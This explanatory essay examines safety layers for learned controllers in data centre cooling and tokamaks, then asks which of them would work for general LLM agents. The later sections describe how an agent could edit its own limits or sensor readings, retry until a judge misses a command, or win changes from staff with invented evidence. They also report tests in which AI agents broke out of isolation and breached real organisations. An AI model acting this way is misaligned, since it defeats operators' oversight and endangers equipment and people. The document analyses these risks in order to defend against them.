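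During Microsoft's Azure outage in Sydney, staff tried to restart the chillers by hand, but the water in the loop was already too warm for them to start, according to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft says insufficient staff numbers contributed to Azure outage in Sydney*. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft's slow outage recovery in Sydney due to insufficient staff on site* explains that switching off the servers removed the source of heat, so the chillers could run again. A manual restart was therefore a working backup only below a certain water temperature. Staff also had to reach the roof, and 13 chillers across several data centres needed manual attention, as Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels* reports. Microsoft concluded that it had too few people on site.

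Newer data centre halls leave operators less time to intervene. The engineering consultancy Cundall says in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* that water temperatures in high-density data centres rise within seconds of a power failure, and that liquid cooling tolerates less variation. An operator who could have intervened in time in a hall of older servers may be hardly more able to do so in a newer hall than at a tokamak.

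### What counts as a neutral state?

The "neutral state" in Google's failover has no published definition, but its meaning is easy to infer for a chiller plant. The machines keep running at their last setpoints or at the values in the site's ordinary rules, and local loops hold those values while someone investigates. The neutral state can't mean "off", because the servers keep producing heat. If the chillers do stop, the remaining safe choice is to switch off the servers, as Microsoft did, which interrupts the service but protects the hardware.

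No fixed set of coil voltages can hold an elongated plasma steady. Its equilibrium is unstable, so even if the voltages are exactly right, the smallest disturbance grows. Setting all the voltages to zero doesn't help either, because the coil currents would decay and change the magnetic field.

A rounder plasma is a safer fallback because it has no vertical instability. But the controller must keep an elongated plasma stable while making it rounder. Even a rounder plasma lasts only until the ohmic coils reach their current limit.

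The only lasting safe state for a tokamak is to have no plasma, and reaching it gently requires a controlled shutdown. In the first TCV demonstration, the learned policy prepared for this shutdown, but if the policy has failed, another controller must do this instead.

While a backup PID controller is idle, its integral term can keep adding up errors that the controller has no way to correct. The term can then reach a large, meaningless value, and the first command after the switch may be violent. Engineers can prevent this by resetting the term or by making the idle controller track the active one's commands. Blending the two controllers gradually also softens the change, but HL-3's blend took 30 milliseconds, and even the slower TCV plasma moves from 1 mm to 5 cm in 26 milliseconds. Jäger and colleagues add that conflicting commands from the two controllers can cancel each other out during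 a blend.

### Protecting the tokamak

A tokamak can have a supervisor, like TCV's, that backs up the position controller and can trigger a recovery or a soft shutdown. These responses suit problems that build up slowly, such as excessive density. A fast vertical displacement is over before a shutdown has properly begun, so only a position controller can deal with it.

If the plasma is certain to be lost, disruption mitigation can still reduce the damage. ITER's planned system will fire shattered pellets of frozen gas into the plasma, so that its energy radiates over the whole wall instead of striking a small part of it. The pellets need time to arrive, so the system must fire them before the disruption for them to help. If it fires them on a false alarm, it ends a healthy experiment.

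Interlocks are the last backup to act. On a small machine such as TCV, it is acceptable for an interlock to cut power and lose the plasma as a final step. On ITER, the resulting disruption is dangerous, and an interlock that dropped a full-power plasma to protect a coil could do more harm than it prevented. ITER therefore needs its backups to act earlier, while a controlled shutdown is still possible.

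ITER's thick conducting vessel slows vertical instabilities, so its plasma should move much more slowly than the fastest plasmas in TCV, giving a backup more time to act. Degrave and colleagues advise adding a fallback controller or an interlock, but an interlock alone would not be enough for ITER.

### What a clean test record proves

Test records for learned plasma controllers are short. Suppose a controller has a probability $p$ of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, satisfies

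$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For ten trials, $p$ is 26%. Ten clean shots are therefore compatible with a controller that fails one shot in four. A team would need 299 clean trials to show that the failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

Xing and colleagues report stable control in more than ten discharges on EXL-50U. If the controller had the 38% disruption rate of the machine's recent campaign, it would complete ten discharges in a row without a disruption less than 1% of the time. With the 15% rate that JET once had, it would do so 20% of the time, and with JET's later rate of 4%, 66% of the time. This comparison favours the learned controller because it had control only for a preset window, while the disruption rates cover whole discharges.

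For a plant that runs continuously, operating time replaces the number of trials. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity* sets out the usual assumption that failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, so the chance of surviving for a time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Running for $t$ hours without a failure then rules out rates above about $3/t$. Zhan and colleagues recorded 2,000 hours without a temperature violation in two Chinese server rooms, which is consistent with up to 13 violations a year.

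Both calculations are unreliable unless the trials are independent. Ten shots with the same network, similar targets and similar plasmas may all miss the one condition in which the network fails. Two thousand hours of operation in mild weather are weak evidence of how a controller will perform in a heatwave. Retraining weakens the evidence further. BCOOLER's networks changed every day, so last month's results came from different networks than today's.

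A backup is even harder to test, because it normally runs only when something goes wrong. Showing that a failover works at least 99% of the time would take 299 successful failovers. Engineers can speed this up by causing faults deliberately, as Jäger and colleagues did on their robot. This is feasible in a cooling plant on a cool day with spare chillers running, but on a large tokamak each failed test could damage the machine.

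The failure rates of the controller and the backup can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. If a learned controller loses 5% of plasmas and a backup fails to save 10% of those, the combined loss rate is 0.5%. But the backup's 10% has to be measured in the states where the learned controller fails, which are likely to be the hardest to recover from.

Testing alone can't show that a system meets the standards of the most safety-critical industries. Hobbs and colleagues cite a requirement in commercial aviation that certain failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying continuously.

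### What a formal proof would have to assume

A proof can cover every state in a region, including states that no test has reached. One common method uses a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a value, much like an energy. If this value always falls while the controller runs, the plant can never reach a state with a higher value, as MIT's *Creating and verifying stable AI-controlled systems in a rigorous and flexible way* (2024) explains. The plant therefore avoids the unsafe states if they all have higher values than the starting state.

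Proving a large neural network safe is difficult, and Hobbs and colleagues think the complexity of such controllers often rules out rigorous guarantees. Runtime assurance avoids this problem because engineers verify the monitor and the backup instead, which can both be simple, and the guarantee holds whatever the network does. They don't have to repeat the verification when the network changes, which would suit a controller like BCOOLER.

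Control barrier functions take a similar approach with a filter that corrects commands instead of replacing the controller. For a cold aisle at temperature $T$ with a limit of $T_{\max}$, a simple version requires

$$\frac{dT}{dt} \le \alpha\,(T_{\max} - T).$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.1 per minute, the aisle may warm by up to 0.3 °C a minute when it is 3 °C below the limit, by up to 0.1 °C a minute when it is 1 °C below, and not at all at the limit. If a command would break this rule, the filter changes it as little as needed to comply. The correction resembles Dalal and colleagues' projection, but starts slowing the warming well before the aisle reaches the limit.

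To apply the rule, the software must predict $dT/dt$. In the simplest model, that is $(P - q)/C$, where $P$ is the heat from the servers, $q$ the heat that the cooling removes and $C$ the heat capacity of the room. The guarantee fails if any of these values is wrong. It also fails if the rule requires more cooling than the plant can supply, for example after a chiller has tripped. Jäger and colleagues add that the filter can switch rapidly on and off near the boundary and wear out equipment, and that finding a valid barrier function for a nonlinear plant with limited actuators is still an open problem.

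Reachability analysis calculates every state the plant could reach from its present one. It can be less cautious than a Lyapunov function but is usually too slow to run during operation. Jäger and colleagues do most of the calculation in advance, and the robot switches between the stored safe regions as conditions change. Their robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when they used a controller trained by imitation. Their model had just two variables, the robot's sideways distance from its path and its heading error. Xing and colleagues' plasma model includes the currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma, which makes the same calculation much larger.

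Xing and colleagues linearise their plasma model around one equilibrium, so a proof based on the linearised model would be valid only near that equilibrium. In the published EXL-50U discharge, such a proof would have stopped being valid at about the time the operators began to reduce the plasma current.

Engineers can make a proof cover more cases by including uncertainty in the model. A proof over the ranges of plasma parameters that the TCV team sampled in training would cover every combination of values within them, including any that training missed. It would still depend on the ranges being wide enough and on FGE describing the plasma correctly within them. An independent monitor could at least check the first condition during a shot by estimating the resistivity and starting a shutdown if the estimate left its range.

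## What did the designers leave outside the safety layer?

The safeguards described so far cover only hazards that somebody thought to include. A correct proof about a plasma's resistivity, for example, doesn't protect against a broken sensor. The designers left things out for different reasons. They deliberately withheld some functions from the learned controller. Some conditions were missing from their simulators and logs because they were too hard to model or had never occurred. Other hazards, such as a falsified temperature reading, don't appear in any published list of constraints.

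### Functions the controller never received

The TCV policy's 19 outputs are all coil voltages. A conventional controller creates the plasma and raises its current before the policy takes over, and Degrave and colleagues note that any other tokamak using their method would need one too. Separate systems heat the plasma with microwaves and neutral beams. The paper doesn't discuss the gas supply that fuels the plasma, but none of the policy's outputs controls it.

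The strictest limit a designer can set is to leave a function out of the controller's outputs. A policy with no output for the neutral beams can't switch them on, whatever happens to its weights or its sensors, whereas a filter that checks each command can make errors. Anyone can verify this limit by reading the list of outputs, and it uses none of the 50 microseconds available for each decision.

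The policy can still affect what it doesn't command. By setting the plasma's shape, it influences the temperature. The withheld system also affects the policy. In the heated experiment on TCV, the policy had to hold the shape and current while that system changed the plasma and the normalised pressure rose to 1.12.

When designers withhold a function from a controller, they also remove a possible way to recover from trouble. TCV's policy can't reduce the heating if a heated plasma becomes hard to control, whereas the DIII-D controller for tearing instabilities could reduce it to a preset minimum.

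For plasma formation, the designers had little choice. Every simulated run started from an existing plasma, so the policy never practised creating one.

At its sites, the team did not let BCOOLER control the order in which the chillers turn on and off. Luo and colleagues explain that the plant could change this order only every few weeks and had to balance how much each chiller ran over several weeks. A new setpoint for water flow, by contrast, takes effect within about five minutes. BCOOLER's networks predict 15 minutes ahead, and three weeks contain about 2,000 such periods.

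A longer forecast would not have solved the problem, because there was too little data to train a model and far too little to test one. If the order had changed every three weeks, a three-month trial would have included about four changes, compared with roughly 13,000 five-minute decisions by BCOOLER.

The team did let BCOOLER decide when to use free cooling, in which cold weather cools the water without the chillers' compressors. Free cooling and ordinary cooling have different commands and constraints. BCOOLER always sends commands for both, and the plant ignores those that don't apply. The plant therefore withholds some functions from BCOOLER only part of the time, and this safeguard works only if the plant correctly identifies its current mode.

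### Conditions missing from the models

The FGE simulator does not model how heat and current spread through the plasma, and it assumes that the plasma is the same all the way around the ring. A tearing instability breaks that symmetry, so the simulator cannot produce one and the policy is never trained on one. The termination condition on the edge safety factor does steer the policy away from some plasmas that are prone to instabilities.

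Some omissions did little harm. Degrave and colleagues report that the policy coped with external heating and with edge-localised modes, which are repeated bursts of heat and particles from the edge of an H-mode plasma. It probably coped because both disturbances appear in the magnetic measurements as errors in position, shape or current, which the coils can correct. FGE also treats coil resistance as constant, although it rises as the metal warms. The policy receives measurements of the coil currents, so it can compensate for the change.

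An omission is more dangerous if the policy has never learned the right response or has no means of carrying it out. For example, pushing the plasma's boundary back to its target doesn't remove a tearing instability. Degrave and colleagues suggest coupling their method to a simulator that includes how pressure and current evolve. That would fill one gap, but the simulator would not include tearing unless it also dropped the assumption of symmetry.

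BCOOLER learned from a real plant, so its data captured effects without needing a simulator to describe them, but only those that occurred while the team was recording. The logs from the hand-written rules covered less than a year. The two trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and one paused during August. Luo and colleagues argue that the varied weather gave them more confidence that BCOOLER would work across the year. That is reasonable for ordinary days, but the trials provide little evidence about how it would perform in the hottest week of a decade.

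A mistake also matters most in hot weather, when the plant may have little spare cooling to correct it. BCOOLER's savings were smaller at high outdoor temperatures and loads, and Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because the equipment was running close to its maximum capacity. In unfamiliar conditions, BCOOLER's filter may reject every action and return control to the hand-written rules, but not if its ten networks make similar wrong predictions.

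The equipment also changes. Mineral scale, dust and biological growth build up on a chiller's heat exchangers over months or years and reduce its performance, and cleaning restores it at once. BCOOLER retrains every day on all its data, but each day adds only 288 examples. With a month of data, only about 3% would reflect the clean chiller one day after cleaning. This error is probably safe, because the chiller performs better than the networks predict. A sudden breakdown would cause the opposite error, which is more dangerous, and Luo and colleagues do not report how many breakdowns their logs contained.

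Rare weather and equipment failure can coincide, as they did in a Google Cloud outage in London in July 2022. The company's incident report, *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022), attributes the outage to the simultaneous failure of several redundant cooling systems, combined with extraordinarily high outdoor temperatures. The report does not mention a learned controller. Oracle and a London hospital trust, Guy's and St Thomas', also had outages in the heatwave, as temperatures reached a record 40 °C (DatacenterDynamics, 2022). Logs from earlier British summers could not have included a day that hot.

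About an hour and a half after the first alert, Google shut down 42% of the region's preemptible virtual machines, which customers rent knowing that Google may stop them at any time. This reduced the heat and freed capacity elsewhere. Two hours later, engineers switched off the servers in the affected data centre. These shutdowns were the decisive safety actions, but none of the learned cooling controllers described here has a command for either, or any other way to reduce the heat that servers produce.

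### Two sensors that disagreed by 2 °F

BCOOLER's temperature limit applied to the main supply sensor, which at times read 2 °F lower than a chiller's own sensor. BCOOLER learned from the data that a setpoint of 47 °F would produce a reading of 45 °F on the main sensor, exactly the limit. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement because the hotter setpoint saved energy while still meeting the constraint.

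Whether it was really an improvement depends on which sensor was wrong. Let $T$ be the true water temperature, $b_c$ the error of the chiller's sensor and $b_m$ the error of the main sensor. With one chiller running, its control loop adjusts the water until its own sensor matches the setpoint $s$:

$$T + b_c = s, \qquad \text{so the main sensor reads} \qquad T + b_m = s - (b_c - b_m).$$

The logs show only the difference, $b_c - b_m = 2$ °F. Many pairs of errors would produce it, and the table lists the two simplest.

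| Faulty sensor | Setpoint | Reading on main sensor | True water temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller's sensor, 2 °F too high | 45 °F | 43 °F | 43 °F |
| Chiller's sensor, 2 °F too high | 47 °F | 45 °F | 45 °F |
| Main sensor, 2 °F too low | 45 °F | 43 °F | 45 °F |
| Main sensor, 2 °F too low | 47 °F | 45 °F | 47 °F |

If the main sensor was wrong, BCOOLER's correction made the water 2 °F too warm even though every reading was within the limit. More data of the same kind would not reveal the error, because the logs look identical whether or not the main sensor was wrong.

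None of the safeguards would reliably catch the error. A setpoint of 47 °F is within the allowed range of 40 to 52 °F. The ten networks would correctly agree on a reading of 45 °F. The automatic return to the hand-written rules depends on a measured violation, and none would be measured.

A simple controller that kept the setpoint at 45 °F would have stayed within the limit in both cases. If the chiller's sensor was at fault, that controller would have wasted some energy but had an accidental margin of 2 °F. An optimiser removes such margins because they appear in its data as wasted energy.

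Repairing a sensor can also cause trouble. Suppose the chiller's sensor was the faulty one and a technician recalibrates it. If BCOOLER still sends 47 °F, the water will now actually reach 47 °F, though the main sensor would at least show this violation. Luo and colleagues plot a sudden jump in the readings after one such recalibration and say such jumps make learning harder. A cautious operator could return control to the hand-written rules until the networks had learned from the new readings.

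Additional measurements could show which sensor is wrong. With a third thermometer, engineers could take the median, as Google did on its server floor. They could also use the heat balance of the water loop, where the heat removed is proportional to the difference between the return and supply temperatures. If the true difference is 10 °F and the supply sensor reads 2 °F too low, the calculated heat will be 20% too high and will differ from an estimate based on the condenser water and the chiller's power. But small differences are normal, since even perfect sensors in different places can measure water at slightly different temperatures.

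BCOOLER's design also limits which hazards an observation constraint can cover. To simplify the controller's task, the team required each constraint to apply to one specific sensor, although its limit could depend on other measurements. A room without a sensor therefore can't have its own constraint. Warmer chilled water removes less moisture from the air, so a building without humidity sensors could become damp while meeting all its temperature limits.

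Degrave and colleagues trained TCV's policy with delayed and noisy sensor readings but describe no training with a failed sensor. The policy has no memory, so it can't detect that a reading has stopped changing. A separate check like those in DIII-D's PACMAN software could detect stale data before it reached the network.

### False readings and false commands

An attacker could produce the same errors deliberately. Several researchers have studied such attacks on building controls, though none of the experiments below targeted a learned controller.

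In *Development of a hardware-In-the-Loop (HIL) testbed for cyber-physical security in smart buildings* (2022), researchers connected real control hardware to a test system for buildings and assumed that an attacker had guessed the control server's password. At 10:00, they raised the supply air setpoint to its maximum of 95 °F and kept it there for an hour. The supply air and the room, normally held at 75 °F, both warmed to 80 °F and did not return to normal until 14:00, four hours after the attack began.

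The false setpoint was within the permitted range, so a range check would have let it through, just as it would let through a mistaken setpoint from a learned controller. If the range had ended at 65 °F, for example, the attack would probably have had much less effect. The narrow operating range Google set for its controller could limit an attacker in the same way, as long as the local equipment enforces the range and the attacker can't edit it.

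False measurements are harder to stop because the controller then chooses the harmful action itself. *On False Data Injection Attack against Building Automation Systems* (2022) describes an attacker who intercepts messages on a building's control network and replaces the room temperature with a higher one. The cooling system then works harder than it needs to, wasting energy and money. In a server hall, a false low reading would be worse, because a filter like BCOOLER's would rely on it and probably allow actions that provide too little cooling.

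Encrypting the network would not stop an attack that changes a temperature signal before software receives it. In the experiments reported in *Trick or Heat?* (2019), electromagnetic interference produced a controllable voltage offset in the sensor's amplifier. Conventional noise filters did not remove the offset, and the converter turned the false voltage into an apparently normal digital reading. The paper proposes an analogue detector that would look for the interference in the circuit itself.

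An attacker may be able to disrupt a data centre's temperature without access to its cooling system. *Thermal Management in Large Data Centers* (2021), a review of security threats, cites research in which deliberately overheating 2% of the servers dramatically changed the temperature across a data centre. The review attributes this vulnerability partly to aggressive power management, in which operators install more equipment than the site could support if it all ran at full power. It also notes that sensors inside the chips measure the temperature of the processor, not the air around the servers, and can miss a local hotspot.

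False readings can also affect a controller that retrains on its own logs, as BCOOLER did, after the attacker has gone. The team checked the data for problems such as missing or implausible values, but a careful attacker would choose plausible ones.

Google's two-layer verification would catch a falsified command that broke a local limit. Gamble and Gao do not mention attackers, authentication or faulty sensors in their list of eight safeguards. Google very likely protects its control networks in ways it chooses not to publish, but outsiders can't assess that protection.

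### When the control system fails

A command can help only if a working control system carries it to the equipment. Two cooling failures show what can happen when that system stops. Neither incident report mentions a learned controller.

In August 2019, servers overheated in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in Tokyo. The cooling control system ran on several computers so that one could take over from another. According to AWS, as quoted in Computer Business Review, a bug in third-party software caused too many exchanges with the cooling equipment during one of these transfers, and the whole control system stopped responding. The extra computers didn't help because they depended on the same faulty software.

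The next layers failed too. The cooling equipment in one Tokyo data centre should have switched to maximum cooling when it lost contact with the control system, but it shut down instead (The Stack, 2026). A "purge" mode for expelling hot air also failed. Staff had little information about the plant's condition and had to inspect and reset equipment by hand. They then found that some local controllers for the air handling units had frozen as well.

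According to AWS's update, reproduced in Elastic's *AWS Network connectivity issues within ap-northeast-1*, the chillers recovered 2 hours and 45 minutes after servers began to shut down. Some hardware never recovered. A failover meant to improve reliability had triggered the bug that caused the outage, and AWS disabled that type of failover. Google's learned controller also has an automatic failover, so the Tokyo outage is a reason to test how the local equipment behaves during and after a transfer.

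In July 2026, a 3-millisecond voltage drop set off a failure at a third-party data centre in the Netherlands that hosted Google Cloud services. According to the incident report (Google Cloud, 2026), the chiller controller went offline and did not signal the water pumps to restart. The chillers still had power but shut down because no water was flowing. An interlock presumably triggered the shutdown, which would have protected the chillers but left the servers without cooling. Construction work had put the redundant cooling source out of use.

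The hall reached 44 °C about two hours after the fault. Monitoring for one storage service had raised a high-temperature alarm within eight minutes, but Google says its engineers were alerted to the rising temperature 80 minutes after the fault. Staff restored the water flow by switching the pumps from automatic to manual, and the site later added a temporary battery-backed power supply for the chiller controllers.

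No limit on commands would have prevented this failure, because the harm came from a missing command. The important design choice was what the pumps should do when no command arrived. The same choice matters for Google's cloud-based controller whenever its link to a site fails. Staff have time to respond if a pump keeps running at its last speed, but not if it stays off until it gets permission to restart.

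### What the public record can show

Researchers have reported failures of learned control on tokamaks, including the snowflake plasma that disrupted on TCV and the DIII-D plasma lost at the minimum beam power. In cooling, Luo and colleagues say that BCOOLER sometimes lost control of the plant but describe no resulting damage. The reports on the outages in London, Tokyo, the Netherlands and Sydney do not name a learned controller as a cause.

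The absence of reports in a small set of cases doesn't show that learned controllers have caused no incidents. Outage reports usually explain what happened to customers in more detail than what happened to the cooling plant. In its London report, Google promised a detailed analysis of the cooling failure, but the report does not contain one. In May 2026, The Stack reported an overheating incident at an AWS site in Virginia that halted trading on the Coinbase exchange, but it could give no cause.

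Broader records have similar gaps. ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026), a Russian news report, gives figures from the Energy Incident Register, which collects public accounts of fires and power failures. In 53 of the register's 93 data-centre incidents, the accounts did not identify the equipment that caused the problem, so they are unlikely to describe the algorithm that was controlling it.

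The register later grew to 174 incidents, but the number from 2024 onwards rose only from 47 to 50, so almost all the additions were older incidents missing from the first count. Near misses are probably even less visible. If a learned controller sends a bad setpoint and the local system rejects it, no customer loses service, and the operator has little reason to publish anything.

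## Which of these safeguards would work for general AI agents?

The controllers in the cooling and tokamak trials could only fill in a fixed list of commands. BCOOLER sent 12 numbers every five minutes, and TCV's policy sent 19 every tenth of a millisecond. A general agent, usually a large language model connected to software tools, chooses its own steps across many tasks. It might read a maintenance log, write a program, change a setpoint and email a technician.

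Industrial sites typically use language models in their business software, perhaps on data exported from the plant, and simpler predictive models closer to the machines. That is the picture in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries in all. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, and the guidance counts building management systems among them. None of the trials described so far put a general agent in control, so the answer has to come from how the safeguards work. They depend on five conditions:

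- The controller has a short, fixed list of commands.
- Sensors can measure the quantities that have limits.
- The plant has a fallback whose behaviour engineers know.
- The plant changes slowly enough, or the backup acts fast enough, for a rescue.
- The controller cannot change the software that checks it.

A general agent may meet all of these conditions or none of them, depending largely on what its operators connect it to.

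### One agent with two kinds of access

A language-model agent running a chiller plant in BCOOLER's place would face the same action constraints if it could only submit the same 12 numbers, through software that checks them. For one site, Luo and colleagues list ranges such as 40 to 52 °F for each chiller's setpoint, 700 to 5,400 gallons a minute for the condenser water and one to three cooling towers. The software would reject a chiller setpoint of 60 °F whether the agent had misread a manual, followed an instruction that an attacker hid in a maintenance log or chosen the number for any other reason.

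But the operators would have to keep all 59 of those constraints, not just the ranges. The number of running chillers can range from zero to three, presumably because the plant can cool its water without them in cold weather. A check on ranges alone would let the agent switch off every chiller on a hot afternoon. In BCOOLER, hand-written rules set the number of running chillers.

BCOOLER's predictive filter could also sit behind the interface. Its ten networks accept any combination of plant state and command, so they could forecast the effects of the agent's proposals. The filter might even be more independent than it was in BCOOLER, because the agent would not use the same networks to choose its commands. But those networks were trained on data from BCOOLER's own operation. If the agent's commands were very different, the networks' forecasts might differ so much that the filter rejected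 most of the commands, or the forecasts might agree but be wrong. The agent could also keep resubmitting until it found a command whose effect on temperature the networks underestimated. Allowing one proposal per five-minute cycle would slow that search considerably.

Limits learned in training would not transfer to a general agent. TCV's policy learned to avoid high coil currents because simulated runs ended when it reached them, and a general agent has not been trained on those runs. Operators can write the limit into the agent's instructions, but that would not prevent the agent from exceeding it.

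An administrator account on the BMS would let the same agent edit the system's limits, readings and rules. An action constraint keeps each command $a_t$ between a lower limit $x$ and an upper limit $y$. When the agent can act only through the checked interface, it chooses $a_t$ and people choose $x$ and $y$. With administrator access, it could choose all three, so the check would still run but the agent could make any command pass by changing $x$ and $y$.

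The agent could also loosen a limit without editing it, because some of BCOOLER's temperature limits depend on other measurements. If a limit requires colder water on hotter days, as in the earlier example, a false outdoor reading of 60 °F on a 90 °F day would raise the limit by 6 °F. An agent could do any of this without intending harm. For example, if someone asks it to clear a recurring alarm, raising the alarm's threshold may be the quickest way to do it.

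| Safeguard | Agent that can only submit setpoints | Agent with administrator access |
|---|---|---|
| Check on commands | Same limits as BCOOLER | Agent can change the limits |
| Predictive filter | Works best for commands like those in its data | Agent can change the limits or the sensor readings |
| Return to hand-written rules | Works if the monitor's sensors are accurate | Agent can edit the rules or disable the trigger |
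| Operator's switch | Agent stays off until a person restarts it | Agent may be able to switch itself back on |
| Hard-wired interlock | Works | Still works, but protects only the equipment it is wired to |

Both columns describe the same agent, so whether a safeguard transfers depends on the interface as well as the agent. A site that kept its checks on separate hardware that a BMS administrator could not access would be better protected than the right-hand column suggests.

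### Testing the boundary

The example assumes that the agent has only the access its operators think they gave it. Engineers cannot be sure of this without checking, and in 2026 AI companies found that it was not always true of their own tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines a test in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined an attack on a real company, Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

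At a cooling plant, engineers could test whether the agent can tamper with its safeguards by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to change a limit, a sensor reading and a fallback rule. Every attempt should fail. They would need to repeat the test after every software update. CISA also advises operators to log an AI system's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines, so an engineer who found an altered limit could see whether the agent had changed it.

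CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out and outside systems have no persistent way in. This suits an agent that only makes recommendations. A cloud-based controller like Google's has to send commands into the site, so it can't fully follow this design. An intermediary that accepts only 12 numbers would keep much of the benefit.

### Harm from permitted commands

An agent can also do damage using only permitted commands. If the interface lets a chiller setpoint move by 0.5 °F every five minutes, 24 moves can raise it from 40 to 52 °F in two hours. An agent could also wear out equipment by repeatedly switching it on and off, as one of Wong and colleagues' simulated agents would have done to real chillers.

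A checker that keeps a record of past actions can stop many such sequences. BCOOLER's rule against switching chillers more than once every two hours already depends on recent history. Researchers have built similar checkers for language-model agents. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a triggering event, a set of conditions to test, and a sequence of enforcement steps. In a chiller plant, a request to start a chiller might trigger a rule that checks whether that chiller has already started four times that day and, if so, refuses the request and alerts an operator.

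Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a checker of this kind can enforce. The checker sees each action before it takes effect and can allow it, block it or replace it. One of Ray's examples is an assistant that makes payments, with a daily cap $c$ on transfers to each recipient. If the assistant has already sent $n$ that day and wants to send $v$, the checker tests whether

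$$n + v \le c.$$

No sequence of payments to one recipient can exceed this cap, provided every payment passes through the checker. A cap on chiller starts would work the same way, with $v = 1$.

But a cap limits only the quantity it counts. If each of three chillers may start four times a day, the plant may have 12 starts a day in total. If the plant can tolerate only six, it needs a separate cap on total starts, and someone has to foresee the need for it.

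A checker that acts only before each command cannot fully enforce some rules. Ray proves that such a checker can fully enforce a rule only if every violation becomes definite at some particular step. "No chiller may start five times in a day" meets this requirement because the fifth start breaks the rule. "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" does not, because the checker can't determine when the payment goes out whether a confirmation will follow, and it can't take the payment back later. A cooling plant would have the same problem with a rule that every chiller the agent switches off must eventually run again. The plant can handle that by other means, such as a timer that returns control to the hand-written rules.

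The objection about permitted commands is therefore weak for harms that engineers can count, such as wear and slow drift, but much stronger for harmful combinations that nobody has thought of. A more capable agent is likely to find more of these combinations. BCOOLER compared commands by their effects over the next 15 minutes, whereas a general agent could plan over several days using weather forecasts and staff rotas.

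### Harm through the people who run the plant

An agent that can't edit a limit may be able to persuade someone else to edit it. BCOOLER's engineers relaxed several of its constraints, but BCOOLER had no way to argue for those changes. A language-model agent could write a detailed case for raising a 45 °F limit to 48 °F.

The case might be correct, since some of BCOOLER's limits were too tight, but it might also rest on invented evidence. CISA warns that language models can fabricate plausible data, and that giving decision makers false information can lead to unsafe conditions, damaged equipment or a halt in production.

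Heavy reliance on an agent can also make staff less able to override it. According to CISA, they may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, and may miss safety problems that the AI has missed. False alarms add to their workload and distract them. An override that works well at first could therefore become much less useful after several years of deployment.

CISA recommends training operators to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings or their own senses. It also suggests putting AI recommendations through a site's existing process for approving changes. For a general agent, that process should cover every proposal to change a limit, a sensor or a fallback rule.

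CISA also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Requiring approval for changes to limits is a better use of people's time than requiring it for every command. People could hardly vet a new set of commands every five minutes, but limits should change rarely enough for an engineer to examine each change properly.

### Limits that no sensor measures

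The chiller agent's limits are on temperatures, flows and counts. In most other work, the important limits are harder to measure. For example, Ray's assistant must never email personal information to anyone not on an approved list. Ordinary software can check the address, but deciding whether a message contains personal information takes judgement. In Ray's model, a judge makes that decision, and it will sometimes block a harmless message or miss a harmful one.

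Misses matter more when the agent can try again. Suppose the judge misses a fraction $\beta$ of harmful messages, and its errors on different versions of a message are independent. The chance that at least one of $n$ versions gets through is

$$1 - (1-\beta)^n.$$

If $\beta$ is 5%, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 92%. A correct range check has a $\beta$ of zero, so a request for 60 °F fails no matter how often the agent repeats it.

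The judge's errors would not be independent, because it would probably treat similar messages alike. This consistency would help against an agent that changed its wording at random, but less against one that learned from each refusal. Ray shows that once blocking affects what an agent proposes next, the judge's error rates on a fixed set of examples may not predict how it performs in use. A test on recorded behaviour can therefore overstate how safe the system is.

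Adding a second judge that reads the same message helps only up to a point. For any given information, there is a best possible trade-off between false blocks and misses, and Ray shows that no combination of judges using only that information can beat it. New information, such as a reading from another thermometer in a cooling plant, can improve the trade-off.

Ray notes that evaluations of existing guardrails for language-model agents, including AgentSpec, report how often agents break the rules in tests. Those rates are useful, but for rules that depend on meaning, they do not provide the guarantee that BCOOLER had for its action constraints.

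### Stopping an agent safely

In Ray's main model, blocking an action is always safe. This makes sense for an email, which does no harm if nobody sends it. In a plant, a missing command can cause damage, as happened when the water pumps stayed off at the Dutch data centre that hosted Google Cloud. A safeguard that blocks a command there has to run something else instead, such as the hand-written rules.

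A plant with a good fallback can tolerate a very cautious checker. Ray points out that a checker may have to block everything to meet a statistical guarantee on misses. That would make an office assistant useless, but a chiller plant would lose the energy savings while its ordinary rules kept the building cool.

Stopping a general agent can be messier than stopping BCOOLER, because its tasks have many steps. If a monitor halts an agent halfway through reconfiguring a BMS, some settings will be new and others old, and nobody may have tested the fallback with that mixture. CISA advises keeping a record of a known good state, so that operators can tell when to restore a system from a backup. But restoring the settings does not undo the agent's other actions, such as sending an email or ordering parts.

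A language model is too slow to control a tokamak directly. TCV's policy has 50 microseconds to calculate its voltages, and a large language model typically takes milliseconds or more to produce a single word. An agent could still choose the targets for the next shot during TCV's 15-minute cooldown. The usual safeguards would work well for that job, because people could inspect the targets and run them in a simulator before the shot.

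An agent could also train a new control network, which would be riskier. Most of the limits Degrave and colleagues describe were in the reward and the termination conditions, and the agent would now write both. A mistake in either would reach the machine through the network's weights, where nobody could find it by inspection. Someone other than the agent would have to set limits on the machine itself, for example in the power supplies or in a monitor that can start a shutdown.

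### ARIA's verified gatekeepers

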